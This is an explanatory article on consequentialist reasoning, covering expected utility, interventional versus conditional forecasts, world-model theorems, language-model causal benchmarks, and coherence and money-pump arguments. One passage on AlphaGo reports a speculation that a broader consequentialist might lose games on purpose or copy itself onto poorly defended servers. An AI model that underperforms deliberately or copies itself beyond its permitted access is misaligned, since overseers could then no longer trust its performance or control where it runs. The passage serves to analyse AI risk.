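# Consequentialist reasoning in humans and AI systems

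## What it means to choose by consequences

Consequentialist reasoning means choosing an action because one predicts that it will lead to an outcome one prefers. For example, people drive to the airport because they want to be in another city the next day and expect a flight to take them there. People also reason this way when they pack for a trip or design a bridge, and a chess program does something similar when it compares the positions that its possible moves would lead to. Philosophers and economists study the subject as decision theory, and computer scientists study much of it as planning.

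This sense of the term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, who set it out in *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on the reference website Arbital. He argues that most of the impact of an advanced AI system, good or bad, would come from its skill at this kind of reasoning or at solving the same problems by other means. Testing that claim, or comparing machines with people, requires a clear account of what the reasoning consists of.

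### Four requirements

In his summary of the idea on Arbital, Yudkowsky gives four requirements. A consequentialist reasoner must:

1. predict, or at least guess, the outcomes of different actions or policies (a policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation, as opposed to a single action);
2. put outcomes in order, from lowest to highest;
3. search for actions that it predicts will lead to outcomes high in that order;
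4. output those actions.

These abilities can occur separately. A weather service only forecasts. A child's wish list ranks outcomes without including any way to get them. Someone who decides they should see a dentist but never books the appointment has forecast, ranked and searched, but has not produced the action. Output in this sense need not be physical, since a chess program can display its move and leave a human to move the piece.

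The reasoning also doesn't have to be slow or conscious. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a person throws a ball at a soda can, and the cerebellum (a part of the brain that helps control movement) does the predicting. But the definition does require that the forecast be the reason for the choice. A spider's web catches flies, but natural selection produced web-building without any forecast about flies. Yudkowsky calls such processes pseudoconsequentialist.

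The list is most useful for exposing assumptions. Writers on AI risk often discuss an imaginary machine whose only aim is to increase the number of paperclips, and they infer that it would try to make itself more intelligent. Yudkowsky points out that this inference rests on several assumptions. The machine must be able to forecast the results of improving itself and of not doing so, and it must predict more paperclips if it does. It must also rank outcomes by their number of paperclips and then output the action with the better forecast. If any of these conditions fails, the conclusion no longer follows. For example, a machine that ranks outcomes by paperclips but can't predict the effects of self-improvement has no reason to attempt it. Any argument of the form "it prefers Y, so it will do X" depends on the same kinds of assumptions, whether it is about a machine, a government or a mouse.

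### The formula and a worked example

Real forecasts are uncertain, so a ranking of outcomes is usually too little to decide with, and the agent needs numbers that show how much better one outcome is than another. The standard way of combining those numbers with the forecasts is to choose the action a for which the following sum is highest:

Σₒ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

Here a is an action open to the agent, and o is an outcome, a way the world could turn out after the action, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. U(o) is the utility of the outcome, a number that is larger the more the agent prefers it. P(o | do(a)) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action. The expected utility of the action is the sum, written Σₒ, of probability times utility over all possible outcomes.

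In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) state the rule in this form and compare it with a rival that uses P(o | a), the probability of the outcome given what one learns from the fact that the agent has taken the action. The two rules agree in most everyday choices, including the one below.

Suppose catching a flight is worth 100 to a traveller and missing it is worth 0, before subtracting the fare to the airport. The train costs 5 and arrives in time with probability 0.80. A taxi costs 20 and arrives in time with probability 0.90. The fares are on the same scale of utility as the flight.

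| Action | Outcome | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Catches the flight | 0.80 | 100 − 5 = 95 | 76 |
| Train | Misses the flight | 0.20 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −1 |
| Taxi | Catches the flight | 0.90 | 100 − 20 = 80 | 72 |
| Taxi | Misses the flight | 0.10 | 0 − 20 = −20 | −2 |

The train has an expected utility of 76 − 1 = 75 and the taxi 72 − 2 = 70, so the traveller should take the train, even though the taxi is more likely to get them there. The taxi raises the chance of arriving by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10, but it costs 15 more than the train.

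Small changes to the case show what each ability contributes. If the flight leads to a job interview and is worth 200, the totals become 155 for the train and 160 for the taxi, so the taxi wins although no forecast has changed. If engineering works cut the train's chance of arriving in time to 0.70, its total falls to 65 and the taxi wins even with the original utilities. If a neighbour would drive the traveller for nothing, with a 0.85 chance of arriving in time, the lift is worth 85 and beats both. A traveller who doesn't think of the neighbour will still take the train, even if their forecasts and ranking are faultless, because they didn't search long enough for options.

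The utilities need not measure money or self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the examples of a person who would rather give to charity than spend on lavish dinners, and of a parent who would die to save a child. Expected utility theory accommodates both. The theory concerns how people ought to choose, and it often predicts their actual choices badly. Even as an ideal it has critics. A companion entry, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists challenges from infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Ordinary people can still be consequentialist reasoners. A traveller who thinks "the train is nearly as reliable and a lot cheaper" has chosen by predicted outcomes without doing any arithmetic.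 The formula is a standard for judging such thinking and does not describe what happens inside a brain or a computer.

### The moral theory of the same name

In moral philosophy, "consequentialism" is the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*. The classic version is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who held that an act is right if and only if it produces the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone. This view is about what makes acts right, while consequentialist reasoning is a method of selecting acts. A person can hold the view without using the method, and vice versa.

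People can reason about consequences without being consequentialists. A burglar who studies when a family leaves the house may hold no moral theory, and a guest who believes that promises bind regardless of their results will still compare the train with the taxi to get to a wedding she promised to attend. And most consequentialist philosophers do not ask people to calculate consequences before they act. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all denied that their principle required it. The encyclopedia compares the principle to the laws of physics, which govern a golf ball's flight even though golfers need not compute forces while they plan a shot. Utilitarians regularly argue that most people, in most circumstances, should not even try to calculate utilities, because they are too likely to make mistakes.

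The two also differ in how they treat bad luck. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, Alice buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager, who dies when the bus has a freak accident. Some utilitarians accept that Alice acted wrongly because the actual consequences were terrible, though they don't blame her. Others judge the act by its foreseeable or likely consequences. Either way, Alice reasoned well if her forecast was sound given what she knew. Likewise, the traveller who takes the train chooses correctly, despite missing one flight in five.

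### Good reasoning and good goals

Being good at reaching outcomes does not mean the outcomes are worth reaching. In the travel example, the train would still score 75 if the traveller were flying somewhere to commit a robbery. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", so a very capable machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach.

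Bostrom illustrates the point in people with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares in the normal way about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, the man prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but notes that the man could be excellent at planning so that his pain falls on Tuesdays.

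Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent agent might not act well, even if moral truths exist and recognising them would move it to do so. It could have flawless means-ends reasoning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those truths. This argument works because he defines intelligence narrowly, and it shows only that such an agent is possible in principle. He accepts that his orthogonality thesis has some limits (a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal) and says it does not imply that giving a machine the goal one wants is easy. Which goals real training processes tend to produce is a separate, empirical question.

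Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why skill and goals are independent in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two minds that start from the same information will tend towards the same forecasts as they improve, because there is only one reality to check forecasts against. Nothing similar makes their goals converge. For example, two opposing generals can be equally skilled but want opposite results.

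*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in Reason, objects to their broader claim that intelligence consists of predicting and steering. The critic argues that this definition merges understanding with acting, so that every intelligent system counts as an agent that shapes the world before anyone has looked at how it works. An economist, the critic notes, can understand markets without directing them. This is a fair complaint about the word "intelligence", but it has less force against the four requirements above, which list forecasting separately from the rest. An economist who only understands markets meets the first requirement and may meet none of the others.

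### Narrow and cross-domain reasoning

A reasoner can be very strong in one domain and unable to reason about any other. A chess program looks many moves ahead and picks its move by the expected result, so Yudkowsky counts it as a consequentialist, but it forecasts only what happens on the board. A human player can also predict consequences beyond the game. In Yudkowsky's example, a player makes a good move to win the game, wins the tournament, rents a car with the prize money, and drives to the supermarket for milk. Yudkowsky calls the ability to trace such a chain cross-domain consequentialism.

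The hard part of choosing by consequences is knowing every link between an action and its outcome. *general intelligence*, another article in the same series, illustrates this with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A prank phone call the night before a game would have disrupted Lee's sleep and made a win for AlphaGo more likely. AlphaGo could not have considered it, because its plans consisted only of legal Go moves. To think of the call, a system would have to know that it had a human opponent, that humans need sleep and play worse without it, that a ringing telephone wakes them, and how to place a call. A system that lacked any of this knowledge, such as one that knew about telephones but not sleep, would miss the plan.

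An agent that understands more of the world has more ways to bring about the outcome it wants. The final position in a real game of Go depends not only on the moves but also on the players' health, the computers, the power supply and the prize fund, and an agent that understood these could intervene in any of them. In a published conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky suggests that a more thorough consequentialist about Go might lose on purpose now and then, so that people keep playing and it wins more games in total, or copy itself onto poorly defended servers to play more often. He describes AlphaGo as only "relatively narrowly consequentialist". By his account, a vastly faster computer that searched the same game by brute force would be a purer consequentialist over the same small domain, but it would still be unable to act outside the game.

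Strength and breadth therefore need to be measured separately, especially when comparing humans with machines. Yudkowsky remarks in the same conversation that programs like AlphaGo are more consequentialist than humans are most of the time, since they look ahead to pick every move, whereas people often act from habit. The chess program Stockfish plays chess better than any living human. But success in one domain is evidence about that domain, and neither example shows whether a program or a person could get the milk. A claim that machines "plan better than people" has no clear meaning unless the domain is specified.

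Breadth may also explain much of why humans are more powerful than other animals. Chimpanzees can reason from a goal back to an action. In an experiment that Döhl reported in 1970, they learned to choose between two keys, one of which opened the first in a chain of five transparent boxes that ended in food, while the other began a chain that led to nothing. This is impressive, but the task involved only boxes and keys. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, each by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Yudkowsky suggests that humans are more powerful than mice because they are better consequentialists. This is plausible, but it rests on a broad comparison between species that also differ in language, in hands and in how much each generation can learn from the last.

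People disagree about how far competence in one domain carries over to another. Driving a red car takes almost exactly the same skills as driving a blue one, so a machine that can drive one is very close to being able to drive the other. Playing Go turned out to depend much less on other abilities than some people expected. They had predicted that superhuman play would require general AI, but AlphaGo achieved it without general AI. Most of the cases that matter fall somewhere in between. A system might, for example, be a superhuman engineer but a poor judge of people, in which case it might design a remarkable machine but fail at any plan that depended on persuading someone to build it.

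## Predicting what an action would lead to

A consequentialist reasoner has to forecast what would happen if it acted, which is easy to confuse with other kinds of forecast. Suppose someone fears a recession and is deciding whether to campaign against the challenger in an election. They could ask for:

- a plain forecast: will there be a recession?
- a conditional forecast, P(recession | win): if we learn that the challenger has won, how likely is a recession?
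- an interventional forecast, P(recession | do(win)): if we made the challenger win, how likely would a recession be?

They need the interventional forecast, rather than the conditional one, to judge whether the campaign is worthwhile. A post about AI forecasting on the blog Astral Codex Ten uses a similar example to show how the conditional forecast can mislead. Voters may turn to the opposition because the economy is already bad, and the bad economy may then continue after the election. In that case, the challenger's victory is a sign of a recession but doesn't cause it.

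### The election in numbers

Suppose the economy is weak with probability 0.5. The challenger wins with probability 0.8 if it is weak and 0.2 if it is strong. A recession follows with probability 0.6 if the economy is weak and 0.1 if it is strong, whoever wins. In 1,000 elections of this kind, one would expect the following:

| Economy | Challenger | Elections | Recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Wins | 400 | 240 |
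| Weak | Loses | 100 | 60 |
| Strong | Wins | 100 | 10 |
| Strong | Loses | 400 | 40 |

The challenger wins 500 times, and a recession follows 250 of those wins, so P(recession | win) is 0.50. She loses 500 times, and a recession follows 100 of those losses, so P(recession | loss) is 0.20. Both figures are correct as conditional forecasts.

Now suppose that someone settles the result from outside, with a campaign large enough to swing any race. The economy is still weak half the time, so the probability of a recession is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. It is 0.35 whether the campaign makes the challenger win or lose. With e for the state of the economy, the two calculations are:

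P(recession | win) = Σₑ P(e | win) × P(recession | e)

P(recession | do(win)) = Σₑ P(e) × P(recession | e)

The two calculations differ only in the probabilities they use as weights. Seeing the challenger win raises the probability that the economy is weak from 0.5 to 0.8. If she is made to win, that probability stays at 0.5, because her win is then not evidence about the economy. The "do" notation represents this kind of intervention, which removes whatever normally determines the election result and leaves every other cause in place.

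Relying on the conditional forecasts leads to the wrong choice here. Suppose a donor can decide the race, defeating the challenger costs 5, and avoiding a recession is worth 100. The conditional forecasts give an expected utility of 80 − 5 = 75 for defeating her and 50 for letting her win, which implies that the donor should pay. The interventional forecasts give 65 − 5 = 60 for defeating her and 65 for letting her win, so the donor should keep the money.

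One can often build an interventional forecast out of conditional ones by comparing cases with the same background conditions. For example, if a recession is equally likely after an election win or loss when the economy is weak, and also when it is strong, then the election result makes no difference to the chance of a recession. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies human and AI forecasting, made this point to Astral Codex Ten. Ten yes-or-no background factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask a human about but manageable for an AI system.

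The method fails if the list leaves out a factor that influences both the election and the economy, or if it includes something that the action itself would change. For example, if the challenger would cause a recession by starting a trade war, comparing only cases with the same trade policy would hide that effect. An experiment avoids both problems. If a coin toss decided each election, nothing that affects the economy could also influence the result, so the conditional and interventional forecasts would agree.

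More observations of the same kind don't help. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a theorem that even complete knowledge of the statistical associations between variables is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. A forecaster who saw a million elections but never observed the state of the economy would still find 0.50 and 0.20, and could not tell whether the challenger causes recessions.

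Counterfactual questions are harder still, because they concern a particular case that has already happened, such as whether a recession that followed the challenger's victory would also have happened if she had lost. The computer scientist Judea Pearl places observational, interventional and counterfactual questions on three levels of a hierarchy, because answers at one level generally don't settle questions at the next. Suppose 60 out of 100 weak economies go into recession if she wins, and 60 if she loses. They might be the same 60, in which case her victory never causes a recession. Or 20 might go into recession either way, 40 only if she wins and 40 only if she loses, in which case her victory causes two-thirds of the recessions that follow it. Assigning blame requires knowing which of these is true, but choosing between actions doesn't.

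### Whether acting well requires a world model

A world model is whatever inside an agent lets it predict what an action would lead to in a given situation. It isn't obvious that an agent needs one. A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting anything, and in 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could come from simple loops of perceiving and acting. The "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people sometimes cite against Brooks, doesn't show that anything that controls a system well must contain a world model. As *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out, the "model" in the theorem could be a rule that prescribes the same action in every situation.

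Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proved two stronger results. Both show that if an agent does well across a wide range of tasks, its choices alone contain enough information to reconstruct the environment.

Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem concerns agents that cope with changes in their environment. Someone alters the environment, for example by fixing the value of one variable, and tells the agent about the change. The agent must then choose well without practice in the new conditions. Its regret, δ, is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy. If regret is zero under every mixture of local changes (changes to a variable that don't depend on the values of the others), one can recover, for almost all tasks, the full causal structure and all the probabilities of the variables that influence utility. If regret is small, one can recover an approximation whose error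 grows in proportion to δ. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good policies for all these changes.

The election case shows how choices can reveal such a model. Suppose an agent bets on whether there will be a recession and wins 1 if it is right. An experimenter tells it that she has made the challenger win and will also force a recession with probability q. The chance of a recession is then q + (1 − q) × 0.35. A competent agent switches its bet to "recession" when this passes 0.5, at q ≈ 0.23. The experimenter can calculate the agent's estimate of 0.35 from this switching point alone. An agent that confused observing a win with causing one would start from 0.50 and switch as soon as q rose above zero. The proof uses such switching points to reconstruct a whole network of causes.

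The theorem assumes that the agent can cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including ones it can't observe, and no human or machine is known to do that. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal structure. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the outcome through the environment, which is a more awkward restriction for the study of choice. For example, the theorem covers betting on a recession but not campaigning to prevent one. Richens and Everitt believe they could drop this assumption, since its main role is to simplify the proofs, but they haven't done so.

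### Agents that pursue goals in several steps

The 2025 theorem covers actions that change the world. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent always sees which state it is in. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and doesn't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the workshop and then starting the machine, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

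The agent must be competent at all goals up to some depth n, which has to be greater than 1. For each of them, it must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability, so δ = 0.1 means that it does at least 90% as well as a perfect agent. Richens and colleagues then prove that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can estimate the transition probabilities with an error of at most:

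|P̂ₛₛ′(a) − Pₛₛ′(a)| ≤ √[ 2Pₛₛ′(a)(1 − Pₛₛ′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Pₛₛ′(a) is the true probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and P̂ₛₛ′(a) is the estimate. For an event with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate's error is at most 0.24 at goal depth 11 and 0.075 at depth 101. For any δ below 1, this limit shrinks towards zero as the depth increases. So even an agent that often fails must have learned a lot about its environment if it can handle long enough goals.

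The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Imagine a robot with a button that opens a door some fraction of the time. An experimenter offers it two ways to succeed. It can raise its left arm and then get at most 30 openings from 100 presses, or raise its right arm and then get more than 30. The robot must commit to one option with its first movement, and a competent robot will usually pick the likelier one. The experimenter repeats the offer with 31, 32 and so on. If the robot changes arms at around 70, the experimenter has learned, without looking inside the robot, that the button works about 70% of the time.

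Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even a partial estimate of the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only at goals it must reach immediately after its first action. If such an agent has to choose a button to press, it only needs to know which one is most likely to work, whether that button works 90% or 20% of the time. Longer goals require the agent to compare one probability with another, and its choices can then be used to estimate those probabilities.

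The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a model, but not that the agent plans with it. A table listing the right move for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem's assumptions without forecasting anything. Finding out whether a real network looks ahead when it chooses requires studying the network itself.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The original proof requires an agent that sees its whole environment and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise, provided δ is below 0.5, and to environments that the agent sees only in part. The guarantee is somewhat weaker. For randomising agents, the maximum error in the example above rises from 0.075 to about 0.12 at the same depth.

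The theorem also requires competence at every goal in a large set, whereas real agents are good at some goals and very bad at others. Richens and colleagues tested agents like this in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell with depth at about the rate the theorem would predict. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a very small environment.

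The assumption that an agent can always return to an earlier state is a more serious problem, because death, bankruptcy and war can't be undone, and good forecasts matter most for such outcomes. The bound is also weak for rare events. If an action causes some disaster with probability 0.001, then at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 the permitted error is almost 0.005, nearly five times the true probability, so an agent could satisfy the theorem without knowing that the disaster is possible.

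The model in the 2025 theorem can leave out causal relations that the 2024 theorem requires. An agent may know what state its action will lead to without knowing which features of that state cause which others. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment.

When the theorems' assumptions fail, the agent may still have a good world model, or it may rely on shortcuts that work only in familiar conditions. The theorems don't establish which, so one has to test the agent.

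### Maps and planets

In an early test, described in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes between intersections in Manhattan. The networks were given no map, but they learned to produce valid routes between new pairs of intersections 96% to 99% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of cases. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal.

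Legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. On a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, a program that picked columns at random would make legal moves in more than 99% of positions, even though it kept no record of the board. Vafa and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, which checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. On a precision score where a perfect map scores 1, a network trained on shortest routes through a city scored 0.10, and one trained on random walks through the same city scored 0.50.

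The researchers then forced the networks off their routes by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones. With 1% of turns replaced, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still completed every route with 10% replaced, and 74% of routes with three-quarters replaced. Each detour is an intervention that puts the taxi somewhere the network would not have gone. Shortest routes contain few examples of what happens after a strange turn, while random walks contain many because their turns don't depend on the destination. These were small networks trained only on directions, so the scores can't be applied to current language models.

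A later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets in motion, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law should have done this easily, since the force follows from the masses and the distance, but the transformer's force predictions were poor. When the researchers fitted equations to these predictions for five samples of solar systems, they got a different law each time, and some of the laws didn't involve distance at all. A comparison model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law in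 every sample.

The network could therefore forecast where a planet would be without a usable account of what moves it. Predicting what would happen if the sun were twice as heavy requires that account. But the failure was partly due to how the network was set up. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a transformer does learn a Newtonian model if it is given only the two most recent positions at a time. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's velocity, which Newton's laws require, whereas a longer history lets the network fit a curve to the orbit instead. Transformers can evidently learn the law, although here the researchers already knew which design would favour it.

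The accuracy of these predictions also depends on the training data. *DoTime* (2026) compares two networks of equal size on artificial time series, one trained on passive observations and the other on the results of interventions. Where a common cause influences both the action and the outcome, as in the election, the network trained on observations predicted the direction of the effect correctly 63% of the time, and the one trained on interventions 78%.

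### Asking language models about the effects of actions

Language models learn from text that includes reports of experiments and explanations of causes, so they might predict the effects of actions better than networks trained only on routes or orbits. But a model can seem to predict an action's effect when it is only predicting what usually happens in such cases. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) tests for this by having language models predict the results of registered clinical trials with and without information about the treatment. The large model's skill score fell from 0.570 to 0.462 without that information, so it made some use of the treatment, but most of its apparent skill did not depend on it.

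Games allow a cleaner test because researchers can replay them with one thing changed. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations trade, expand and fight. The researchers gave eleven language models written reports from saved games and asked them to predict how each game would develop. They also asked what would happen after a specific change, such as adding to one civilisation's treasury. To find the right answers, they ran each game with and without the change. To limit costs, they tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort and on a tenth of the questions.

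Most models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance. Opus 5 did best, with 0.33 on a scale where 0 is the baseline and about 0.92 is the most anyone could achieve. The models were much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Li and colleagues score size predictions as 1 minus the total error divided by the total true effect, so a model that always predicts no effect scores 0, and a negative score is worse than that. If a change adds 10 points and a model predicts 25, its score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5, even though it got the direction right. Opus 5 scored −0.08 and Sol −0.60, and nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3.

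The game's randomness can't explain the negative scores, because it also affects a prediction of no effect. The models overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much after trivial placebo edits as after real ones. A manual on the game and a set of tools helped Sol a lot, raising its score for size to +0.13. In a smaller experiment, Sol also improved when it wrote a program to simulate the game and based its forecast on 50 runs. The program is an explicit world model, apparently a better one than Sol used when it reasoned freely.

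A model's skill at plain forecasts was a poor guide to its skill at interventional ones. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven at predicting how quantities such as a civilisation's economy or army would change, but it scored only 0.16 on the direction of effects, half of Opus 5's score. The difference seems to matter for decisions. Li and colleagues had four models advise the same game-playing agent in 36 games, and compared the results with those the agent got by reviewing its own plans. On average, advice from Kimi K3, the best of the four at plain forecasts, lowered the agent's score by 0.66 points, while advice from Opus 5 raised it by 1.28 and advice from Sol by 1.40. Four advisers are too few to establish a general rule, and Sol gave the most useful advice despite estimating the size of effects poorly. An adviser may not need accurate estimates of size if it can tell which available plan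 is better.

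## Ranking the outcomes

An agent that can't be sure what will happen needs to know how much it prefers one outcome to another. Suppose someone would most like to spend their holiday in Japan, would next prefer Portugal, and would least like to stay at home. If they can simply pick a holiday, this order is all they need. But suppose they have to choose between Portugal for certain and a coin toss between Japan and home. If home is worth 0 and Japan is worth 1, the coin toss is worth 0.5. Two people who rank the holidays in the same order should then choose differently if Portugal is worth 0.6 to one and 0.4 to the other. The first should take Portugal, and the second should toss the coin.

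An ordinal ranking contains only the order of the outcomes, while a cardinal ranking also contains the relative sizes of the gaps between them. One can find a person's cardinal ranking by varying the odds of a gamble. If they are indifferent between Portugal and a 60% chance of Japan (with home otherwise), then Portugal is worth 0.6 to them on a scale where home is 0 and Japan is 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so a scale on which home is 20, Portugal 80 and Japan 120 leads to the same choices. Squaring the original numbers would preserve the order but change some choices, because Portugal would fall to 0.36 and a coin toss between Japan and home, worth 0.5, would become the better option.

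### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which agents have preferences that fit a scale of this kind. Their theorem concerns preferences between gambles, including "gambles" with only one possible outcome. In its usual modern form, it has four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
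- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble on A or C when the chance of A is high enough, and keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to an otherwise identical gamble that might yield B instead.

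If an agent satisfies all four, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The holiday example shows roughly why. Continuity means that some gamble between Japan and home is exactly as good as Portugal, here one with a 60% chance of Japan. Independence means that replacing Portugal with this gamble doesn't change how good a larger gamble is. A coin toss between Portugal and Japan is therefore as good as an 80% chance of Japan and a 20% chance of home, since 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. Every gamble can be reduced in this way to a single probability of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the gamble with the higher probability.

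An agent can dislike financial risk and still satisfy the axioms. For example, a person may refuse to bet £1,000 on a fair coin toss because losing £1,000 would hurt them more than winning £1,000 would help. But the theorem applies only to agents that satisfy the axioms, and gives no reason to expect that any real agent does.

### The argument from exploitation

Some writers on AI risk, including the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Yudkowsky, have offered such a reason. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs a simple version of their argument:

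1. An agent that violates any of the axioms will accept some series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.
2. Highly capable AI systems will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Highly capable AI systems will therefore satisfy the axioms, and will behave as if they maximised expected utility.

Someone whose preferences violate transitivity can lose money through a series of trades called a money pump. For example, a trader might prefer bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots. She starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. She preferred what she got at every step, but she now has the apple she started with and is 3p poorer. If she repeats the cycle 1,000 times, she loses £30.

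Bales rejects both premises as they stand. Philosophers have built money pumps against violations of transitivity, completeness and independence, but nobody has built one for continuity. Consider an agent that would not accept any risk of C, however small, to get A instead of B. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and also to avoid a 0.001% risk. The penny buys a lower risk each time, so the agent isn't certain to lose, though its choices may look foolish. A system that assigned infinite disvalue to some catastrophe might behave like this. Dropping continuity still leaves a formal model of the agent, but one that rules out less behaviour.

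The case for completeness is also disputed. Suppose someone can't compare a career in law with one in music, and a slightly higher legal salary wouldn't change that. She is willing to swap the higher-paid legal job for the music job, and then the music job for a lower-paid legal job. If she makes both swaps, she has taken a pay cut for nothing. But she can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up, which doesn't require her to decide whether law is better than music. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that no money pump establishes completeness for AI systems. Bales suspects that one does if the aim is only to model a system's behaviour, rather than to describe how it decides, but he doesn't try to settle the question.

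### Whether capable agents avoid exploitation

The reason for expecting capable systems to avoid exploitation is that developers, competition and AI tools will all push systems to become more competent, and losing money for nothing is incompetent. But companies also face strong competition, and many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every member is consistent:

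| Board member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Companies still keep this system, presumably because its advantages outweigh the danger or because almost nobody exploits it.

To exploit an agent in this way, someone has to know about its inconsistent preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right things to trade. A swindler will usually find it easier to lie, and an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still believe a lie. Making a system's preferences consistent also takes effort that developers could spend on making it better at spotting fraud. Satisfying the axioms exactly across a detailed description of the world takes an impractical amount of computation. Even a system that could design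 its successor might not want to remove its circular preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor might pay to get A rather than C, which the original system would consider a waste.

Bales concludes that competitive pressure probably moves AI systems towards consistency, especially in situations they often meet and where inconsistency would put them at a disadvantage. This is much easier to defend than the original conclusion, and it is close to a view Yudkowsky has also put forward, that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent to humans. A system could fit this description and still be inconsistent in unfamiliar situations.

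### What counts as an outcome

Even if the argument succeeds, the fruit trader could deny that she is inconsistent. Perhaps she wants a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, and is happy to pay a penny for each. If "a banana at noon" and "a banana at two" are different outcomes, her preferences aren't circular. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this type of objection in *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018). Any behaviour, even a stone lying still, maximises expected utility if we assign utility 1 to that behaviour and 0 to everything else.

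The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes how moral philosophers take a theory that doesn't judge acts by their outcomes and construct a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. For example, a theory might hold that people must follow the Ten Commandments because God wills it. The consequentialist counterpart ranks every outcome in which the agent breaks no commandment above every outcome in which they break one. This is possible because philosophers now usually take an act's outcome to include everything that would be true if someone performed it, including the fact that they performed it.

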